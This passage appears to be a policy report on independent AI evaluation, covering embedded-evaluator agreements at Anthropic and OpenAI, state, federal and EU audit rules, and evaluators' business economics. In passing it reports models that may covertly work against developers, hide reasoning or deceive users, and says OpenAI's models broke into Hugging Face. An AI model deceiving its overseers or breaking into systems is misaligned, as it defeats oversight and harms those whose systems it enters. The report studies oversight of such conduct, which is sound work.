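Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic had announced, did not get such terms in October. Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. METR, a non-profit, therefore has the strongest published terms at Anthropic, and no commercial evaluator has comparable terms there.

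### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their first assessments mainly cover *alignment* (whether models act as their developers intend) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. The table compares these agreements with the two Anthropic arrangements that have the most public detail.

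| Evaluator | Task | Time and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (non-profit) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (non-profit) | One chapter of a risk report | Not announced | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI (commercial) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
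| Goodfire at OpenAI (commercial) | Studying models' inner workings during training | Not announced | Goodfire will publish findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI (non-profit) | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a planned second test of monitoring | Not announced | Findings public after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (non-profit) | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

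Apollo has to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and data, training records and access to intermediate versions of the models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that this covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, creates a security risk or needs protection as intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

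Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo can suggest people. They work on OpenAI's equipment and must keep a record of formal conversations. If an unapproved employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for part of a training run. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.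 The rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI control whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in an employee's memory.

Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. These terms give readers a good idea of what is missing. But OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion as well as incidental secrets, and readers might then have to decide largely on trust whether to accept Apollo's judgement.

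Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

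Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI announced the programme as a check on models during training and internal use, so the public version of the report will leave out some of the models of most interest. If Transluce found that an internal model often deceived its users while a released one did not, it could publish only the finding about the released model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take unresolved disputes with the company directly to the committee. The committee could act on an alarming result, but outsiders might not learn about it.

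METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its output. METR can set its own priorities within that run, test intermediate versions of the model and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

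Goodfire's job resembles ordinary contract work more than an independent assessment. Its researchers will use the company's platform to watch training runs, find faults and improve alignment. In the announcement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work may well make the models safer, but it will do less to help an outsider decide whether OpenAI's claims are true.

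OpenAI and the four evaluators have said little about timing. Transluce's account includes no limit on how long OpenAI may spend reviewing its report, and Apollo has given no publication date. A delay of several months could make a report on a current model irrelevant, even if the text stayed the same. METR proposed in October that developers commit to timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

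### The argument over control

The developers first asked for much more control than they got from METR and Apollo. On 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The previous month, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. One of the two sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

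Anthropic replied that the report described some of its discussions inaccurately. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they had learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are consistent with the core of the report, since Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports, and a broad power to redact can give a developer considerable control even if it never approves the whole text.

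Developers have reason to worry about secrets, because an embedded evaluator could learn how a company trains its best model and then go to work inside a competitor. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But the information a rival would most like to have can also be what shows whether a model is dangerous. For example, a new training technique might be both a trade secret and the reason a model has started to hide its reasoning.

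Critics compared the terms OpenAI published in November with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator and had the final say on much of what they could investigate. Transluce itself wrote that its access as an evaluator was not comparable to an employee's.

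OpenAI's safety staff defended the programme, saying it gives evaluators deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the choice of evaluators was good and the work valuable, but thought the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support that criticism, since an employee doing similar work would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

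In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that Meinke complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. He said that evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

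Neither side publicly identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. If Apollo examined one stage of training and found that it rewarded deception, it could reject its first claim, that training gave models no incentive to deceive. If it found nothing, it couldn't confirm the claim, because the incentive might have come from a stage it didn't see. Chen's answer is a reasonable defence of starting with the largest run, which is an obvious place to look for new problems, but it doesn't show that this run is enough to support a conclusion about training as a whole. Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and expected that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

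### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, when they investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on the same incident.

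OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the former employees described. They denied that anyone was fired for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said all three had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

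The former employees called these reasons a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

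Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

No one outside the company can settle this from the public statements. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. The employees' accounts are more specific, but they have an obvious interest in how the dismissals look. Both sides agree that contact with outside evaluators was at least part of the dispute, and that may be enough to make other employees cautious. In a joint letter, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had previously been a normal part of the job.

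They also asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators and to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The terms it gave Apollo the following month set clearer rules, with a list of approved employees and a record of formal conversations. Employees on the list now have less reason to fear a misunderstanding, but it is harder to report a problem quietly because the company will know who spoke to whom.

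### What this means for a small firm

A developer has more bargaining power than a small evaluator mainly because it has more alternatives. If negotiations fail, OpenAI can approach another of the few dozen evaluators. The evaluator has only a handful of other developers to turn to, and a contract with a public body may not give it access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Without standards, Chowdhury said, developers could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report.

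METR and Redwood, two well-known non-profit evaluators, stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. A start-up that earned a third of its revenue from the developer it was evaluating would have a stronger reason to soften its wording.

New firms also need Anthropic's approval to publish while they build a relationship with it. This can make it harder to win other customers, because independent publications are one of the main ways to show that they are worth hiring. Even SecureBio, which had government contracts and an established virology test, started in the lowest tier. A start-up with no record could spend its first year doing good work that it can't show to potential customers.

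Embedded work also takes up a large share of a small team. Six people for four months, as in Apollo's agreement, is two person-years of work and would take half the staff of a 12-person firm. If the developer also barred those six from working at a competitor during that time, the firm would have only six people for all its other customers. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the developers evidently don't apply such a ban to whole organisations, but a firm needs enough people to form separate teams.

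A small firm can partly protect itself before signing an agreement by asking for the right to disclose its access, list the requests the developer refused, and say when a redaction has weakened its conclusions. Transluce obtained all of these rights, and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A developer that intends to cooperate gives up little by granting them. A firm should also define its question narrowly enough to answer with the access on offer. If it can examine only one training run, it can responsibly report on that run, but it shouldn't agree to certify the developer's training as a whole.

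Evaluators have more leverage when they ask for the same things. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo's complaint in December shows that a commercial evaluator can publicly criticise a customer while still working for it, but Apollo is one of the best-known evaluators, and OpenAI would attract attention by dropping it. A little-known start-up could lose the same argument in private, and the developer could hire a firm that asks for less.

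## What would create lasting demand for independent evaluation?

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators in the autumn of 2026, but no American law required them to, and neither company has to sign new agreements when these end. Evaluators need repeat customers to hire staff and plan ahead. A developer might return because it has promised to, because the law requires it, because its customers insist, or because an insurer won't cover it otherwise.

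The law is more likely than corporate customers or insurers to make developers keep paying for close scrutiny of their most advanced models. But so few companies train such models that even a strict law would support only a small industry. Corporate customers and insurers could bring in many more buyers, though mostly for simpler tests of everyday products.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review lists. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, looking especially at cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that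 this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should oversee the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

Only the external assessment creates work for outside evaluators, and the accord specifies little about it. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence test, method, duty to publish or schedule for repeating the assessment. A company could claim to have kept its promise after hiring a consultancy once to review its monitoring software, or after admitting a team like METR's for a year. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that Trump also described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

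On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA (2026) reported. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The White House named no auditors in the announcement, and none of the six companies appears to have named one under the accord by 5 December.

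Four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor. OpenAI took about nine weeks to get from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access to its announcement of four agreements, and it already knew some of those evaluators well. The deadline favours organisations that a developer has worked with before, or large firms with standard contracts and spare staff. Anthropic and OpenAI might also argue that their existing evaluators meet the commitment, since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". Any new work would then have to come from the other four companies, and even that might be unpaid, because non-profits such as METR take no money from developers.

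The administration has also changed its mind about evaluators before. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters worry that AI could cause human extinction. Those ties had nearly ruled out third-party evaluation. By the time of the accord, some of the evaluators had met CAISI, so the distrust had at least eased. But the administration's support may not last, which is a risk for any evaluator that hires people because of it.

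The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, which included internal and external security testing, offer some evidence about that bet. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Declining to comment doesn't show that a company stopped testing, and the article also described real progress on red-teaming, though it noted that companies might have done the same work without the pledge. That makes it hard for an evaluator to tell how much of its business depends on a pledge until the pledge lapses.

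The White House accord may matter most as a draft for legislation. Its text suggests that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

### Checking promises or judging safety

In a law, "independent audit" can mean either a *compliance* audit, which checks whether the developer did what it promised, or an *adequacy* assessment, which checks whether keeping all those promises would make its models safe enough.

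Suppose a developer's safety policy promises that two specialists will spend a week trying to use each new model for cyberattacks before release. A compliance auditor would check the dates, read the specialists' records, interview them and find out who approved the release. The developer would pass if the specialists had done the week's work. An adequacy assessor would ask whether a week was long enough, and might run a longer test. If the assessor's team got the model to break into a well-defended network after a month, the developer would have passed the compliance audit with a dangerous model.

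A compliance audit mostly involves examining records and internal controls, which accounting and consulting firms already do for other industries. An adequacy assessment needs people who can judge tests and often run them, expertise that most of the specialist start-ups sell. A law that requires only compliance audits may therefore create more work for large audit firms than for small evaluators.

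Compliance audits also give developers a reason to promise less, because each additional commitment gives the auditor more to check and the developer another way to fail. An adequacy assessment removes much of this incentive, because the assessor can find a modest policy inadequate.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028, to audit their compliance with the law's safety and transparency rules. It is the first American law to require these audits. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

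Those rules require the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a developer commits in its framework to having an outside evaluator test every major model, it has to do so, and the auditor has to check that it did. The developer still decides how much outside testing to promise. The law requires the framework to describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no minimum number of tests. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

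The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. An accounting firm with no such experts of its own could therefore qualify by contracting with a small evaluator, which would do the technical work while the accounting firm held the audit contract. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

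The audit report must cover the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This gives the auditor some public record of its work, which many private testing contracts do not.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and far less for the largest developers. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit are probably stronger reasons to comply than the fine.

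Audit requirements can also disappear before they take effect. New York initially passed a similar measure, as the NYU center noted, but Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in the state's current law. California does not require audits either, and two of its bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may be an auditor rather than who must hire one.

### Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, an amendment in *Senate No. 3224*, part of a large economic development bill, would require large developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit. Developers would also have to update their own reports on catastrophic risk at least every 180 days and compare each risk with its previous level.

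According to *Economic Development Bill*, state senator Will Brownsberger's summary of the package, large AI companies would have to undergo in-depth independent safety testing every four months to identify any remaining catastrophic risks. This would give independent evaluators more work on a fixed schedule, whether or not developers had promised such testing.

The technical reason for testing this often is that a developer can release several models in a year and keep training a model after release, so an annual test may describe a system that few people still use. But Apollo's first assignment at OpenAI lasted four months. With evaluations every four months, an evaluator that took that long each time would start the next one as soon as it finished the last, and would in effect have a permanent team at the developer.

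Anthropic and safety groups supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing a September report by The Information. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as an attempt to set the country's strictest state safeguards. OpenAI has supported other compulsory audits. It endorsed the Illinois law, and in September it backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, though CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that it had not endorsed the whole bill.

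### The federal FRONTIER Act

That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create demand for compliance audits and adequacy assessments. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step.

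The compliance audit would be annual and would apply to any "large" frontier developer, defined as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. This would cover a start-up that has spent heavily but sold little, which the Illinois revenue test would miss.

A developer counts as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. Such a developer would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that the government has licensed to assess AI systems. The IVO would judge whether the developer's policies, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and would report simultaneously to the developer and the government at least every six months. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a commentary from the Foundation for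 American Innovation, King praises this design because it requires an adequate safety framework without fixing technical standards in law.

The bill defines a model as adequately safe when its catastrophic risks have been reduced enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. A cyber start-up can measure how well a model breaks into networks, but weighing that danger against the model's value to medicine or industry requires different skills. Small firms would find it easier to work for an IVO than to become one. The bill allows an IVO to subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules as the IVO on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

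A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A 30-day violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, which gives developers a much stronger reason to hire an evaluator on time than the Illinois penalty does.

But the work might start slowly. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. A new office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and would then need time to assess applications. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the office used all 180 days, the duty could not begin before the middle of 2028. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to establish the office. It lists many other jobs the office would have, from setting minimum standards for safety frameworks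 to reviewing incident reports.

The bill's reach has already shrunk. A June draft would have required large developers to undergo audits by IVOs twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The July version limits IVO audits to very large developers. It would also override state rules on AI audits, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law among the override's targets. An evaluator preparing for audits in Illinois could still sell similar services under the federal law, but if a later version kept the override and dropped the audits, neither law would require what it sells.

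### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties outside evaluation to each model rather than to a fixed schedule. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to test such a model itself and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

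The developer can do without independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

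This second exception is reasonable, since a rule that nobody can meet would either stop releases or encourage developers to hire unqualified testers. But if nobody is qualified to test for a particular risk, developers don't have to pay anyone to do it, so start-ups have less reason to learn how. The American bill has a similar weakness, because very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a licensed one has room for a client.

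Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it manages systemic risks. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit is €300 million. European law therefore allows much larger fines than Illinois law does, although the European duty to use outside evaluators has more exceptions.

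| Rule | Who has to buy | What they buy | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance audit | Every year from 2028 |
| Massachusetts proposal | Large frontier developers | Compliance audit and independent risk testing | Audit every year, testing every four months |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Compliance audit | Every year |
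| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Adequacy assessment by an IVO, as well as the audit | Continuous, with reports at least every six months |
| EU code (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Independent model evaluation | For each model, with exceptions |

### How much work would the laws create?

The size of this market depends on how many developers there are, how many evaluations each must buy per year, and how much staff time each evaluation takes. The Illinois law will likely cover only a handful of companies for now, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also spoke of a handful of companies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

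We assume that eight developers count as large, six of them very large. We also assume that a compliance audit takes 12 staff-months (three people for four months), and that a risk evaluation and a six-monthly IVO report each take 24 staff-months, the size of Apollo's assignment at OpenAI. For the price, we assume $30,000 per staff-month. The price and the audit time are guesses, but they give a sense of scale.

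| Rule | Staff-months a year | Full-time staff | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 8 × 1 × 12 = 96 | 8 | $2.9 million |
| FRONTIER Act | (8 × 1 × 12) + (6 × 2 × 24) = 384 | 32 | $11.5 million |
| Massachusetts | (8 × 1 × 12) + (8 × 3 × 24) = 672 | 56 | $20.2 million |

The strictest of the three would create work for 56 people, but METR alone has nearly that many staff, and there are already a few dozen evaluators. The whole market would be worth $20.2 million a year, about one seventy-fourth of the valuation at which one start-up, Irregular, was raising money in September. Adding the rows would exaggerate the total, because a developer could use much of the same work to satisfy several laws, and the federal bill would replace the state rules.

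The estimate could easily be too low. If each Massachusetts evaluation needed separate teams of the same size for cyber security, biology, manipulation and loss of control, the total would rise to 2,400 staff-months, or 200 people, which is enough work for several healthy small firms. But there would still be only eight customers, and an evaluator that fell out with one would lose access to an eighth of the market.

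The small number of very large AI developers is a problem for the idea of a competitive market in verification. Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes the independent verification organization (IVO) model, welcomed that idea in the FRONTIER Act. With six very large developers, six IVOs could have one client each, or three could have two. An IVO that lost its only client would have to find another quickly or close. The bill's sponsors seem aware that the market might not develop well, since the bill would require Congress's auditors to report on it every year.

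Demand would grow much faster if the rules required an evaluation of each model instead of an annual audit of each company, because a developer with ten models needs only one company audit a year. Only a handful of models now exceed the American computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If each evaluation took 24 person-months, evaluating 30 models would employ 60 people for a year, and evaluating 200 would employ 400. The European approach is closer to requiring an evaluation of each model, although its exception for models similar to earlier ones would remove some of the work.

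### Corporate customers

A bank that wants an AI agent to handle customers' accounts can refuse to buy one until an independent evaluator has tested it. The supplier then has to pay for a test or lose the sale, which may be worth more than any fine. The bank decides what the test covers and can ask for another test when the contract comes up for renewal.

Customers already create demand for independent security checks of American software companies. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines how a supplier protects data. No general law requires the report, but a supplier may find it hard to sell to large companies without one.

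In AI, much of this demand is still a prediction. The National Law Review's article on Illinois predicts that the new audits and disclosures will change supplier contracts and the checks that companies make before buying. A customer that can read a developer's published audit might ask other suppliers for one, or it might equally decide that the published audit is enough and not pay for its own testing. The businesses in Singapore's assurance pilot had their AI products tested, but the scheme found the testers for them, so it doesn't show how many would have looked for testers themselves.

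AIUC-1 is an attempt to build something like SOC 2 for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance. To get a certificate, a company must have an outside auditor examine its controls and have its agent tested for failures such as leaking data or producing harmful output. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance linked to the certificate, so at least one company has bought testing to get insurance. One well-publicised customer is weak evidence of a lasting market, but the quarterly tests are the kind of repeat business evaluators need.

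The number of possible buyers is also much larger. If 2,000 companies that sell AI agents each bought one staff-month of testing a year, they would keep about 167 people busy, three times as many as the Massachusetts proposal would under the first set of assumptions. With 250 times as many customers, losing one would hardly matter. But, as in the Singapore pilot, the tests would cover everyday products rather than unreleased models. They might check, for example, whether a customer-service agent gives unauthorised refunds.

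### Insurance

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it may want an honest test more than the company it insures does. It can refuse to cover a company that hasn't had its AI tested, or charge it more. Suppose a company that sells an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of a mistake that costs $5 million, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If a $30,000 test and the repairs that follow cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls by $50,000, and the insurer can offer a discount larger than the price of the test. The insurer would want a new test at renewal, or sooner if the company changed the agent.

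To calculate this, the insurer needs to know how often agents fail and how much testing helps. Both are hard to estimate for a new product that changes every few months. Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose insurer uses such a clause gets no discount for testing its AI. It may look for separate AI insurance, which would help schemes like AIUC-1, or it may carry the risk itself.

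Insurers are less likely to pay for tests of the worst dangers. Illinois and the federal bill both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million would bear no more than 5 per cent of a $1 billion loss, and it would lose the same amount if the damage were ten times greater. It has good reason to test for common failures that cost a few million dollars, but little reason to fund months of research into whether a model could escape its developer's control. The largest developers can also afford to go without insurance, so an insurer that demanded such research might lose the customer.

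## Can a small evaluation firm survive as a business?

A small evaluator can survive, but it is hard to do so by selling one-off tests of the most advanced models. Each test takes weeks of work by highly paid people, and much of that work can't be reused for the next customer. The start-ups that have attracted a lot of investment mostly sell something reusable, such as a private set of test questions or software that customers run themselves. Investors' spending on these firms is much better documented than the firms' revenue from customers.

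### What a custom test costs

METR's plans give a rough idea of what it costs to test advanced models. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so $15 million comes to more than $300,000 per person, or $25,000 a month. The $15 million was a fundraising target rather than actual spending, and METR gets a lot of free model access from developers, so a commercial firm's costs could be higher or lower.

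Suppose a start-up with 12 people spends at that rate, or $3.6 million a year. Three find customers, keep the accounts and look after security, and nine do the testing. If customers paid for every day the nine worked, the firm would have 108 staff-months to sell each year and would need to charge about $33,000 for each to break even. But testers also write bids, learn about new models and wait for contracts to start. If customers pay for three-quarters of the testers' time, the break-even price rises to about $44,000. A job the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, which used six people for four months, would then have to bring in more than $1 million, and losing it would cost the firm about 30 per cent of its income.

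The next job may not be much cheaper to do. If the firm tests whether outsiders can trick a bank's AI agent into revealing account details, it has to imitate the bank's systems, invent customer records and work out which disclosures would break the bank's rules. A hospital that wants a similar test has different systems, records and rules. The firm can reuse its attack methods and the software that runs the agent but has to rebuild most of the rest. Contracts from DSIT, the European Commission and OpenAI have also limited what suppliers can do with their tests afterwards.

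### Published and private benchmarks

A firm can avoid some of this by writing one benchmark and running it on every new model. Publishing the benchmark attracts attention, but then anyone can run it without paying, and developers can train towards it. A developer whose model does badly on a public legal benchmark might buy thousands of similar questions and train the model on them. The score may then rise much faster than the model's ability to do other legal work, even though nobody has cheated. Liao (2025), in *Why eval startups fail*, an essay about companies that sell AI tests, accuses Meta of going further and training its first Llama model on test data.

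Benchmarks also go out of date because customers start to care about different abilities. In 2022 and 2023 the popular ones covered basic knowledge and chat style, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. Developers then turned to hard mathematics and coding, and now to complete professional tasks. An evaluator that wrote an excellent chat benchmark in 2023 would find few buyers for it today, even if the questions had stayed secret.

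Keeping the questions private slows the first problem. Vals AI does this with its tests of professional work. According to Sacra's *Vals builds proprietary vertical benchmarks*, the company accumulates answer keys, grading rules and examples that are hard to obtain, for jobs such as reading long credit agreements. Vals can reuse this material for several model launches and several customers.

Suppose a private benchmark costs $300,000 to build and $5,000 to run, and the firm charges $25,000 per run. The firm makes $20,000 on each run and recovers the cost of building the benchmark after 15 runs. Five developers that each release three models a year would provide enough runs in one year. But if the best models get nearly everything right after eight runs, nobody needs a ninth, and the firm is $140,000 short. Krishnan says that models now master old benchmarks within months, so this is a serious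 risk even for a firm that keeps its questions secret.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret. An evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers to get the model's answers, so each run gives the developer a copy of the test unless it agrees not to keep one.

### Software and monitoring

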